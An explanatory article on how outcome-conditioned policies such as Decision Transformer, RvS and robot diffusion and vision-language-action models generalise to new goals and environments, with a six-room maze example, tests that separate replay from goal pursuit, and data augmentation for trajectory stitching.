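# Generalization of outcome-conditioned policies to novel goals and environments

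## What are outcome-conditioned policies, and in what ways can a goal be new?

An outcome-conditioned policy is a model that chooses actions based on the current situation and a stated outcome. It learns by imitation from records of what a person, robot or program did and what happened as a result, which show which actions tended to precede which outcomes. A user then specifies an outcome, called the *commanded outcome*, and the model imitates the recorded behaviour that led to it. The idea developed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to earn reward. Robots that take verbal commands now use it, and chatbots tuned to follow instructions use a looser version.

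Outcome-conditioned policies have difficulty when a user asks for an outcome that nobody in the training data achieved. They sometimes behave sensibly anyway, and researchers have made conflicting claims about how.

### A maze with three recorded walks

Take a building of six rooms. A central hall has doors to a north, an east, a south and a west room. The west room has one more door, in its south wall, into a storeroom. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which here is just the room the walker is in. An *action* is a move through a door. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one walk, and a *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The records hold three walks:

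- the north walk: west room, hall, north room
- the east walk: south room, hall, east room
- the storeroom walk: west room, storeroom

The simplest way to learn from them is *behavioural cloning*, supervised learning that imitates the recorded action in each state. A cloned policy doesn't take a destination as input, so in the hall it goes north half the time and east half the time, as the walkers did.

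A policy that takes a goal as an input is hard to train from records that omit what the agent was trying to reach, as they often do, or that show it failing to get there. *Hindsight relabelling* treats a state that the trajectory later reached as the goal of its earlier actions. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The relabelling is valid because a goal influences what the player does but not how the puck moves. On a puzzle where the learner flips bits one at a time to match a target pattern, a standard algorithm solved patterns of at most 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

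Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on the relabelled data. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, imitated the data instead, reasoning that any trajectory is a successful demonstration of how to reach the state it reached. Each pair of an earlier and a later state in a walk gives one training example, so the three walks give seven.

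| State | Recorded action | Goal added in hindsight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| west room | go east | hall | north walk |
| west room | go east | north room | north walk |
| hall | go north | north room | north walk |
| south room | go north | hall | east walk |
| south room | go north | east room | east walk |
| hall | go east | east room | east walk |
| west room | go south | storeroom | storeroom walk |

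### The training objective

Training adjusts the policy π so as to maximise the average log-probability of the recorded action *a*, given the state *s* and a goal *g* that the same trajectory reached later:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of relabelled examples, which is seven in the maze, and the subscript *i* indexes them. The logarithm is zero when the policy assigns probability one to the recorded action, and it falls toward negative infinity as that probability approaches zero.

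If the network could store each case separately, the solution could be found by counting. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives it as the share of recorded segments starting in state *s* and ending with the commanded result that began with action *a*. When the policy is in the hall and its goal is the east room, the share for going east is one. When it is in the west room with the same goal, the share is zero divided by zero, because no walk contains that pair of state and goal. The objective therefore doesn't constrain what the policy does there, and its behaviour depends on how the network generalises from its seven examples. The pair lies outside the *training support*, the set of states, goals or pairs of them that occur in the data.

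*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) applies Bayes' rule to the same solution and shows that the learned probability of an action is proportional to how often the recorded behaviour took that action in that state, multiplied by how likely the outcome was to follow. So the policy copies the recorded behaviour but gives more weight to actions that were more likely to be followed by the outcome. This predicts past behaviour, which may not be the best way to bring the outcome about. In a one-state example with two tasks, policies trained to imitate relabelled experience performed about 13 per cent worse than the policies that had produced it.

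Ghosh and colleagues prove a more favourable result. In a deterministic environment, with data from a policy that might try any action, the perfect imitator also maximises the probability of reaching the goal. But this means only being at the goal at the end, so a rambling walk is as good a demonstration as a direct one. Relabelling also discards information about failures. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that a trajectory that misses its original goal never counts as evidence against the actions that led to the miss.

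The main alternative to imitation is *temporal-difference learning*, which learns the value of a state from the estimated value of the states that follow it. For a goal *g*, the value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s* satisfies

$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over what may happen next, *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below one. In the maze, the east walk gives the hall a high value for the goal "east room". The move from the west room into the hall comes from a different walk, but it ends in the hall, so it acquires nearly the same value. Information has passed between two trajectories, and a policy that follows the values will make a trip that no walker made. Nothing in the imitation objective does this explicitly.

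### What can fill the place of the goal

So far *g* has been a room. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) lets *g* be any function of the trajectory, and uses the same objective whether the outcome is a future state or the average reward over the remaining steps. If the outcome is a score, it usually needs a deadline too, because the right action can depend on how many steps are allowed. In a toy environment from Srivastava and colleagues, earning one point within one step requires a different action from earning one point over two steps.

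A verbal instruction can take the same place, though a human annotator then usually supplies the label. π0.7, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, accepts all these kinds of conditioning at once. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) train the model to maximise the log-likelihood of recorded actions given a context that can include an instruction, images of the scene as it should soon look, the length of the episode, a quality rating from one to five and a label for mistakes. They randomly drop parts of the context during training so that the model also works when some are missing. Because the ratings distinguish good episodes from bad ones, the training data can include failures, and at run time the operator asks for high quality, high speed and no mistakes.

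Several families of models share this pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed *upside-down reinforcement learning*, in which the model takes reward as part of its command instead of predicting it. The command specifies how much reward to get and in how much time. Ghosh and colleagues called their loop of acting, relabelling and imitating *goal-conditioned supervised learning*.

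*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) treats control as continuing a sequence, much as a language model continues a text. Each time step has three items: the return-to-go (the total reward still to come), the state and the action. A transformer takes the last several steps as input and predicts the next action. In training, the return-to-go is the total reward the trajectory actually collected from that step on. In use, the operator sets the return they want, and the program subtracts each reward as it is received, so that the target always covers only the reward still to come.

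A *diffusion planner* produces a whole trajectory by removing noise from a random one in many small steps, with the commanded outcome shaping the result. *Vision-language-action models*, which include π0.7, start from a network pretrained on images and text and learn to output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) identifies the first as RT-2, which wrote robot actions as text tokens. *Instruction-tuned language models* are trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions with correct responses. They fit the definition least well, since their actions are words and their training examples aren't relabeled in hindsight, but they too learn to imitate a response given a statement of what someone wanted.

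Researchers still use score conditioning. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) conditions a robot model on a binary good-or-bad label for each action. The label comes from a separate network that estimates how much better than expected the action turned out, so the system combines value estimates with imitation. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a model to predict such labels directly.

### Five kinds of novelty

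"The model had never seen this goal" can mean at least five things, and they are not equally demanding.

The kind of novelty that seems mildest is a *new pairing* of a familiar start and a familiar goal, such as the trip from the west room to the east room. Walkers left the west room twice and reached the east room once, but never in the same walk. Collecting more data may not help. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) observe in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that if none of the people or programs that produced the data ever makes the whole trip, even an infinite number of their trajectories will not include it.

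A goal can also lie *outside the trained range*, such as a room nobody entered or a score higher than any on record. Schmidhuber hoped that a policy could extrapolate to "even more reward within even less time". Srivastava and colleagues give the example of someone who has hit a ball a few times and should know to hit it harder to make it go faster. Some such commands are impossible. No policy can get from the south room to the east room in one move, so we learn nothing about how a policy works when it fails to do so.

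A goal can also be a *new combination of conditions*, where some trajectories in the data meet each condition but none meets all of them. For example, the data may include walks that end in the east room and walks that pass through the north room, but no walk that does both. Diffusion planners have attracted particular interest for such goals because a user can apply several conditions to one plan.

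A *new type of task* is a larger step. If every command in training named a room to reach, "count the doors" requires a kind of behaviour with no recorded example. What counts as a type depends on how one sorts tasks, so headline results need to be checked for whether the type of task was new. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no laundry training data. The skill came from data on other robots, so this is closer to a new pairing of robot and task than to a new type of task.

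Last, the goal can stay the same while the *environment* changes. Locking the door to the east room can change which action is right, while repainting the hall doesn't. But even changes that look harmless can affect a policy's performance. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

Real tests often involve several of these kinds of novelty at once. For example, testing a policy in an unfamiliar kitchen involves a new environment and, very likely, new pairings of starting positions and goals.

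### Replay, recombination and flexible pursuit

There are three competing explanations for how well or badly a policy does on a new goal. In *replay*, the policy reproduces a whole training trajectory, with at most small local corrections. In *recombination*, also called stitching, it joins pieces of different training trajectories into a path that no single one contained. In *flexible pursuit*, it chooses actions because they lead to the commanded outcome, so its behaviour changes when reaching that outcome requires a different action.

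If the policy starts in the west room and is commanded to reach the east room, a replaying policy repeats one of the two recorded walks that began in the west room and ends up in the north room or the storeroom. A recombining policy reaches the east room by following the start of the north walk and then the end of the east walk. A policy capable of flexible pursuit takes the same route, so this test cannot distinguish it from a recombining one. Locking the door between the hall and the east room, and opening a visible passage from the north room to the east room, does distinguish them. A policy capable of flexible pursuit now goes through the north room, but a recombining policy cannot, because no recorded walk used that passage.

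Success on familiar goals is even weaker evidence, since a policy may not be using the goal at all. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the version that received them. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the camera image nearly determined the action.

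Even when a policy uses its goal, its results can be hard to interpret, as the Decision Transformer shows. Chen and colleagues tested whether their model was merely imitating the best part of its data by comparing it with behavioural cloning on the top tenth of the data, ranked by return. Averaged over a set of simulated movement tasks, the Decision Transformer scored 56.1 and the cloning 56.7, which is about what we would expect if the model picked out good trajectories and copied them. On the Atari game Breakout, where data were scarce, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, against 28.5 for cloning the top tenth and 138.9 for cloning everything. There it must have drawn on mediocre trajectories as well as good ones, but it may have used them only to learn the game better, without joining pieces of them into new routes.

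More than one of these explanations can apply to the same system. A policy might replay practised movements, such as closing a gripper, in an order it has never performed. π0.7 has separate components that could behave differently. One model splits the instruction into smaller steps, another generates images of what each step should achieve, and the policy itself produces the motion. When Ai and colleagues coached the robot aloud through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person chose the order of the steps. The finished task was new, but much of the recombining happened outside the policy.

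Which explanation holds matters for safety because it determines how far a system built by imitation will pursue outcomes beyond its data. Amin and colleagues state the usual view, that a policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. If behaviour is mostly replay, this view is roughly right, and someone who inspects the data has a fair idea of what the system can do and how it will fail, which is by repeating a familiar behaviour in the wrong place. If the system recombines parts of its demonstrations, inspecting the data is less reliable, because harmless parts can combine into harmful behaviour that appears nowhere in the data. Chen and colleagues warned that malicious reward design could produce unintended behaviour in models that act on a desired return. This warning applies more strongly to models that pursue their commanded outcomes more flexibly, because a careless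 or hostile command could lead them to use means that nobody demonstrated.

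## What test could tell pursuit of an outcome from replay of training trajectories?

A useful test needs a case in which replay and flexible pursuit lead to different actions. Two artificial policies for the six-room building show why most ordinary test cases don't qualify. A *lookup policy* stores the seven training examples. Given a room and a goal, it finds the best-matching example and repeats its action. A *pursuing policy* has a floor plan, corrects it when a change comes into view, and takes the first step of the shortest open route to the goal. The recorded walks all followed the shortest route, so the two policies choose the same action in all seven examples.

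| Situation in the hall | Goal | Action needed | Lookup policy | Pursuing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as recorded | east room | go east | go east | go east |
| walls repainted | east room | go east | go east | go east |
| as recorded, new command | north room | go north | go north | go north |
| east door locked, passage open from north room to east room | east room | go north | go east | go north |

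A *nuisance change*, such as repainting the walls, alters the scene or the instruction but not the required action. A *counterfactual change*, such as locking the door, makes a different action necessary. A nuisance change tests whether a policy still recognises a familiar situation. New paint could confuse both a policy that pursues an outcome and one that replays trajectories, so we can't use success or failure to tell which kind we have.

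In the third row, changing the command changes the required action, but the lookup policy still gets it right because its records include a goal for every action. Obeying a changed command therefore shows pursuit only if the right answer is also missing from the records.

An overall success rate can hide the difference between the two policies. Suppose a test has 90 trials in the ordinary or repainted hall and 10 with the door locked. The lookup policy succeeds on the first 90 and fails the rest. A pursuing policy that fails one trial in ten in every setting also succeeds on about 90 overall. On the 10 locked-door trials, however, the lookup policy never succeeds, while the pursuing policy succeeds on about nine.

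The counterfactual case should also be no harder than the familiar ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model moving around a grid, and changed the grid in ways that kept the task equally difficult. It warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. In the maze, the detour through the north room takes two moves, so it should be compared with another two-move trip, such as the recorded one from the south room to the east room.

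### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats that press a lever for food. A rat might press because it expects a food it wants, or because being in the box triggers a practised response. Psychologists distinguish the two with *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the food unattractive after training and then check whether the rat still presses.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever's food in one group and to the free food in a control group. In a final test where the lever produced nothing, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control group. The control group was needed because an aversion to any food might have reduced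 pressing. Food was withheld because rats that received the food they now disliked could have learned to press less during the test itself.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts that after long training, animals often keep pressing for a food they would now refuse. But long training doesn't always produce a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments in which rats could earn food only while a tone sounded. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought food, but remained sensitive to devaluation even after 66 sessions when only half the tones did. An observer who saw only trained rats pressing during tones would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

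Much of this design carries over to machines. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a version for AI agents. The experimenter trains one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is worthless, and finally tests it without feedback. Testing without feedback is easy with a network that no longer learns, though a model that takes its recent history as input could still adjust within a trial.

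Devaluation doesn't carry over directly to outcome-conditioned policies. A rat has its own liking for the food, which the experimenter can change without involving the lever, but an outcome-conditioned policy gets its goal from the user. The nearest equivalent to devaluation is a new command, and the lookup policy passes that test. A closer match to the locked door is *contingency degradation*, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes alongside devaluation. The experimenter starts giving the animal the food whether or not it acts, and the animal acts less. The food is as attractive as before, but acting no longer affects whether the animal gets it.

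The animal and human work also shows how such a test can mislead. Some experimenters devalued a snack by feeding people until they were full, and interpreted continued key-pressing as habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They replaced food with money, so the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of their 107 participants then behaved in a goal-directed way, and habit-like responding was more common where the devaluation had been less effective. Similarly, a robot that reaches for a cup's old position may not have detected that the cup moved, in which case the trial provides little evidence about how it chooses actions.

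Passing the test is also ambiguous. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a simple task can be solved in many ways, so behaviour alone "constrains little". They would also silence the pathway from cue to response inside the network to see whether sensitivity to the outcome returns. This is possible only if someone can find that pathway. Otherwise, the practical alternative is to use several unrelated counterfactual changes, since a stored response that happens to fit one is unlikely to fit them all.

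### A robot that repeated its demonstrations

The most direct evidence of replay comes from *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied a robot arm picking up a cup. The arm was controlled by a *diffusion policy*, which turns camera images into a sequence of movements by the same noise-removal process as a diffusion planner. Such policies typically have over 100 million parameters and learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. They work well even though engineers train them well past the point at which their error on unseen data starts to rise. When training stopped at that point, the policy couldn't yet accurately reproduce even the movements it was trained on.

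For the cup experiment they recorded 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 cup positions spread over a table, and left a square in the middle empty. One fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist supplied the images. After confirming that the policy could reproduce the demonstrations, they tried four kinds of change:

- placing the cup between trained positions
- moving it slowly through the empty square, from one trained position to another
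- moving it gradually out of the fixed camera's view
- leaving it in a trained position and adding objects such as tape or a hammer, altering the shadows, or replacing the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog

Moving the cup is a counterfactual change because the arm has to reach somewhere else. The tape, the hammer and the animal pictures are nuisance changes because they leave the cup in place.

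To measure replay, He and colleagues defined a *similarity score*:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{produced},\,\text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest},\,\text{second nearest})}$$

The score is 1 minus a ratio of two distances. The numerator is the average distance between matched points on the policy's movement and on the closest training demonstration. The denominator is the distance between that demonstration and the second closest one. Suppose the two nearest demonstrations are 10 cm apart on average, and the robot's movement stays 1 cm from the nearer one. The score is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two demonstrations scores 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. The score doesn't measure quality, so a perfect copy of the wrong demonstration also scores 1.

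In every test, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training movements. When the cup was between trained positions, the policy closely matched a demonstration for one of the surrounding positions instead of blending them. With distractors, the score for the nearest demonstration stayed close to 1, and He and colleagues report that the policy seemed to default to one or two sequences. When shown a picture of a cat, the policy still made a recognisable reach for a cup.

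The strongest evidence against pursuit comes from the test with the cup between trained positions, where a policy that aimed at the cup should have landed somewhere between the demonstrations, but this one didn't. When the cup is in a trained position, a policy that pursued it would also follow that position's demonstration, so both explanations predict a score near 1. Most of the distractor tests also fail to separate the two explanations. The policy chose the correct demonstration in five of seven altered scenes, and some of its apparent fallback behaviour may have been the right response to a cup that hadn't moved. The test with the cup out of view is hard to interpret because a pursuing policy might not have been able to tell where to reach.

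He and colleagues then built a policy that could only replay recorded movements. Their *Action Lookup Table* turns each camera frame and arm position into a short numerical code. Training makes the codes similar for two altered versions of the same frame and dissimilar for different frames. At run time, the policy finds the stored code closest to the current one and outputs the movement recorded with it. If the closest code is too different, the policy flags the scene as unfamiliar.

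On the trained cup positions, the table and the diffusion policy both completed the task every time, while a simpler lookup that compared raw pixels succeeded 63.3 per cent of the time. The table needed about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy needed 2.65 seconds and 5.3 gigabytes. Because a table is enough to succeed at this task, success is poor evidence that a policy does more than a table does. The result doesn't prove that the diffusion policy works as a table internally.

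It is less clear how far the finding extends. The policy had only one skill and wasn't given a goal, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a user asks for a different outcome. Thirty demonstrations is also very little data. In a toy version, a large diffusion model trained on 20 points from the outline of a star reproduced those points, while the same model trained on 100,000 points learned the whole outline. He and colleagues acknowledge that robot policies may generalise similarly once they have enough demonstrations.

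*Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a later version of the work, compares three other policies on the same data. A transformer policy called ACT blended neighbouring movements but coped badly with unfamiliar images. GR00T, a vision-language-action model with extensive pretraining, blended movements and coped well. Imitating a small dataset therefore doesn't inevitably produce replay. But blending isn't pursuit of an outcome either. The average of two reaches will often reach a cup that stands between their targets, and it may also hit an obstacle placed there.

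### Controls for a convincing test

Even a well-chosen counterfactual change can give a misleading result, so a convincing test also needs an audit of the training data, a replay baseline, a record of what the policy did in failed runs, and evidence that the task was still possible after the change.

The audit checks that the supposedly new cases are absent from training, including as near-copies. A popular maze benchmark turned out to have leaked test cases into its training data. Near-copies are also a hazard in PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a target position. Its public data contain 185 original demonstrations, each in 101 slightly noisy variants, so removing one trajectory leaves 100 near-copies behind. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, kept all variants of a test case out of the recordings their system could retrieve.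 Their main test used 96 episodes from 21 trajectories that their models had never been trained on.

A *replay baseline* is a program that can only repeat recorded behaviour. Its score on the same test shows how much success replay can explain. Jia and colleagues included one in a study of planners that use a world model, which is a network that predicts the result of a sequence of actions. The planner tries many sequences and keeps those whose predicted result looks most like the goal. Their results on PushT follow, with two figures where they tried two world models.

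| Method | Uses a world model | Episodes solved, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| replay of the nearest recorded stretch | no | 39 |
| goal-conditioned behavioural cloning | no | 41 |
| average of the 30 nearest stretches | no | 44 |
| search from random sequences | yes | 62 and 68 |
| search from a "warm start" | yes | 80 and 79 |
| known solution | no | 96 |

The warm start replaces 100 of the search's 300 initial random sequences with retrieved demonstrations. The planner then refines all 300 over 30 rounds, evaluating 9,000 candidates with the world model, so it does more than replay the demonstrations. The gap between the planner's 80 and the cloned policy's 41 therefore measures what this search adds over cloning. Copying one recording scored 39, so the cloned policy did barely better than replay.

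That near-tie is limited evidence because neither method knew where the block was. Both received only the pusher's current and goal position and velocity. A cloned policy with a camera might do much better. The methods also succeeded on some different episodes despite their similar totals. The cloned policy alone solved 9, and the averaged recordings alone solved 12, so a replay baseline is most informative when researchers compare it with the policy episode by episode.

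Replay can compete much better with trained policies on robots that take verbal commands. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tested a retrieval program on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. The program compares the current images, arm position, instruction and recent history with stored demonstrations, then blends the movements that followed the 13 best matches. It succeeded on 91.7 per cent of attempts with no policy training, more than three of the nine vision-language-action models tested. Copying only the single best match, which is closer to strict replay, gave 78.6 per cent. Removing the instruction lowered success by 27.1 percentage points, so a program can depend heavily on a command even if it only retrieves and blends recorded movements.

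Grachev and colleagues then changed the scenes in seven ways, including the camera angle, the wording, and the appearance and layout of objects. The retrieval program lost 9.3 points, the smallest drop of any policy in the comparison. Robustness to this mixture of changes is therefore weak evidence that a policy pursues an outcome. Some of the changes don't affect which movement is correct and others may, so an average over all seven can't show which kind a policy handles.

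They also improved on the idea behind the similarity score by measuring how close held-out demonstrations come to the training data. Without this baseline, a small distance between a model's movement and a training movement might only mean that there are few sensible ways to do the task. For all eight models that allowed the comparison, the model's movements were closer to a training movement than the held-out demonstrations were.

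Recording how policies fail can distinguish between those with identical scores. If the east door is locked, one policy might push at it until time runs out, while another goes to the north room but misses the passage. Both fail, but only the second changed its route. Researchers have labelled the failures of some commanded robots in a similar way.

Jia and colleagues did something similar for their planners by checking how the world model rated a solution known to work. In 29 of one planner's 34 failures on PushT, the model rated the known solution higher than everything the search had tried, so the search had missed it. On Metaworld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this never happened in the 67 failures checked. The planner had always tried something that the model rated at least as highly as the known solution, so a longer search was unlikely to help.

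The last control is to show that success was possible. Jia and colleagues ran the known solution on every PushT episode and it worked all 96 times, so the failures there were due to the methods, not the task. The official Metaworld test failed this check because it placed the goal 100 steps away and the planner could plan only 30 steps ahead, so no plan could reach it. For the locked door, the equivalent check is to have someone walk from the hall through the north room and confirm that they come out in the east room.

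## Can a policy reach a familiar goal from a starting point never paired with it?

The locked door tests for flexible pursuit. Recombination is easier to test for because the building doesn't have to change. The tester only has to command a trip that the records contain only as separate parts, such as the one from the west room to the east room.

Early answers to whether imitation can produce such trips conflicted. Chen and colleagues reported experiments in which the Decision Transformer seemed to join trajectories. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave theoretical and experimental evidence that policies conditioned on a score can't do so in general, even with infinite data. Ghugare and colleagues then pointed out that researchers were using the word "stitching" for three different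 abilities:

- finding a good route that is rare in the data, by assembling more examples of it from pieces of other trajectories
- judging and repeatedly improving on policies other than the ones that produced the data
- finding a path between two states that never occur in the same trajectory

Collecting more data will eventually provide plenty of examples of a rare route, but it won't provide any of a trip that none of the data's sources ever makes. Ghugare and colleagues studied the ability to find such trips and named it *combinatorial generalisation*. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) calls it *goal stitching* and notes that it matters even when every demonstration is perfect. For example, flawless recordings of a robot moving one object don't show it moving two in a row.

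### Why more data doesn't supply the missing pair

The central example from Ghugare and colleagues has five states and two actions, up and right. One data collector always goes up, from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and the other always goes right, from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. Each supplies half the trajectories. A walker who reaches state 4 or 5 stays there. The example is the six-room building without the storeroom, where state 3 is the hall and going from state 2 to state 4 is the trip from the west room to the east room.

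A cloned policy that takes no goal, trained on the pooled trajectories, chooses each direction in state 3 half the time, so half of its walks from state 2 end in state 4. Ghugare and colleagues measure how often one state follows another with a discounted probability, in which each further step counts for γ times as much as the one before. For the cloned policy, the probability of state 4 after state 2 is

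$$P_{\text{cloned}}(4 \mid 2) = (1-\gamma)\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{2} + \frac{\gamma^3}{2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\gamma^2}{2}$$

With γ = 0.9, this probability is about 0.4. In the recorded trajectories it is zero, because the collector who passes through state 2 always ends in state 5. It would stay at zero however many more walks the same two collectors recorded.

On average, the cloned policy visits each state as often as the two collectors did together. But each collector keeps to one destination for a whole walk, while the cloned policy can switch between the collectors' behaviours at any step. Hindsight relabelling takes each goal from a single trajectory, so it leaves out the trips that such switches make possible.

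Combinatorial generalisation compares success on two sets of state-goal pairs, those that the cloned policy would produce and those that the collectors did produce:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim \text{cloned}}[\text{success}(s,g)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim \text{collectors}}[\text{success}(s,g)]$$

A policy generalises well in this sense if the difference is close to zero. The usual guarantees for supervised learning don't cover this difference. Under them, a model with low error on enough training examples will also have low error on new examples *from the same distribution*, which here means further walks by the same collectors. A policy could make no errors on that distribution and still fail every trip from state 2 to state 4.

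A policy may still succeed without a guarantee. To see how, Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformers on a similar five-state environment ten times, each from a different random initialization. Three of the ten models made the unrecorded trip. From the starting state, those three went up whatever the goal was, as every recorded walk from there had done. The other seven went right whenever the commanded goal was state 4, whatever state they were in, as the recorded walk to state 4 had done. Both rules fit the training data perfectly.

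They then removed the lucky rule by changing the data so that the right action in the starting state depended on the goal. All ten models failed. In a larger environment with seven states, where the lucky rule was the only shortcut, all ten models succeeded before the same change and none did after it. The successful models had technically joined two recorded walks, but they would have taken the same action in the starting state whatever the command. Their success is therefore poor evidence of a general skill of recombination and no evidence of pursuit.

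### Mazes that exclude the test pairs

If imitation can't be relied on to join trajectories, we need another explanation for its good scores on benchmarks meant to require joining. The best known of these is D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour that includes mazes for a rolling ball and for a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of D4RL's test pairs of start and goal were already in the training data. The program that collected the data had travelled from one starting region to a few goal regions, and the tests used similar regions. The program's direction also depended largely on where it was. In the top row of the smallest maze it always went right, so a policy could do well there without using the goal.

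Ghugare and colleagues kept the mazes but collected new data. They divided each maze into regions that overlap only slightly, and gave each region its own collector, which travelled between random points inside it. Because the starts and goals are random, the data contain movement in both directions along a corridor. Each test puts the start and the goal in different regions.

They tested two kinds of policy, and both struggled. One was RvS, the method of Emmons and colleagues, which uses a plain network that takes the current state and the goal. The other was a Decision Transformer given a goal in place of a score. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that RvS succeeded 17 per cent of the time in the smallest ball maze, 1 per cent in the medium one and 3 per cent in the large one. The tasks were possible with this data,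 since a diffusion planner built to join short segments solved all of them.

Ghugare and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on ten times as much data of the same kind, ten million recorded steps in all. As expected from the five-state example, its success in the ball mazes hardly improved. Adding layers to the network made no difference over the range they tried.

In another version, the command is a score. The agent sees a simulated room from its own viewpoint and earns one point for each of two keys it picks up. One collector always fetched one key, and another always fetched the other, so every recorded trajectory scored 1. At test time, the command was a score of 2.

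This command is harder than a new pairing in one respect, because no trajectory had ever earned that score. The analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows why this matters. They prove that a score-conditioned policy falls short of the commanded score by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where ε measures how random the environment is, *H* is the number of steps, and α is the lowest probability, over the possible starting states, that the recorded behaviour earns exactly the commanded score from there. For the two keys α is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply.

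Even scores that do occur can be too rare to learn from. In another of their examples, the only scores that would lead a policy to the better action have a probability below 10 to the power of −*H*/2. When *H* is 20 steps, that is less than one trajectory in ten billion. Temporal-difference learning avoids this problem because it needs only examples of each single step, which are common, rather than a complete trajectory in which every step is right.

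### Writing the missing pairs into the data

Since the trouble is that certain pairs never occur in training, Ghugare and colleagues tried adding them. Their method, *temporal data augmentation*, changes only the goals in the training examples:

1. Before training, sort all recorded states into groups of nearby states. They used 20 groups for the smallest maze, 40 for the medium one and 80 for the large one.
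2. Draw an ordinary training example, consisting of a state, the recorded action and a goal reached later in the same trajectory.
3. Half the time, pick another recorded state at random from the goal's group. This *waypoint* may belong to a different trajectory.
4. Pick a state that came after the waypoint in the waypoint's own trajectory, and make it the new goal.
5. Train the policy to take the original action, given the original state and the new goal.

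In the six-room building, one of the seven training examples is "in the west room, go east to reach the hall". The hall also occurs in the east walk, followed by the east room. Replacing the hall with the east room as the goal gives the missing pair, "in the west room, go east to reach the east room". The east walk already shows what to do in the hall, so the policy now has an example for every step of the trip.

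The augmentation raised the success rates of both RvS and the Decision Transformer on five of six tasks in the ball and ant mazes. Luo and colleagues report that, in the ball mazes, two variants of it raised RvS's success rate from 17 per cent to 97 and 76 in the smallest maze, from 1 to 55 and 21 in the medium one, and from 3 to 38 and 31 in the large one. These are big gains for about five lines of code, but RvS still failed more often than not in the large maze.

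These gains reflect the training data more than the policy. The augmentation program joins the trajectories before training, so the policy imitates examples that already include the new pairs. A policy that could only look up stored examples would benefit in the same way.

The method also depends on a good measure of distance between states. In the six-room building, two walks pass through the same hall, but a rolling ball almost never has the same position and velocity twice, so the method needs a rule for which states are close enough to count as a meeting point. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) calls joining paths at a shared waypoint *exact stitching* and joining them at mismatched waypoints *generalised stitching*. To prove that their augmentation approximates one real join, Ghugare and colleagues have to assume that nearby states are about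 equally easy to reach.

That assumption fails when two points are on opposite sides of a thin wall. They may be centimetres apart but far apart on foot, and a program that groups them together will teach the policy a route through the wall. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) raises a similar objection, that augmentation may select goals the agent cannot reach. The right distance measure is even less obvious for camera images. Ghugare and colleagues used straight-line distance and still improved RvS on all four of their image tasks, including the one with two keys, and the Decision Transformer on three.

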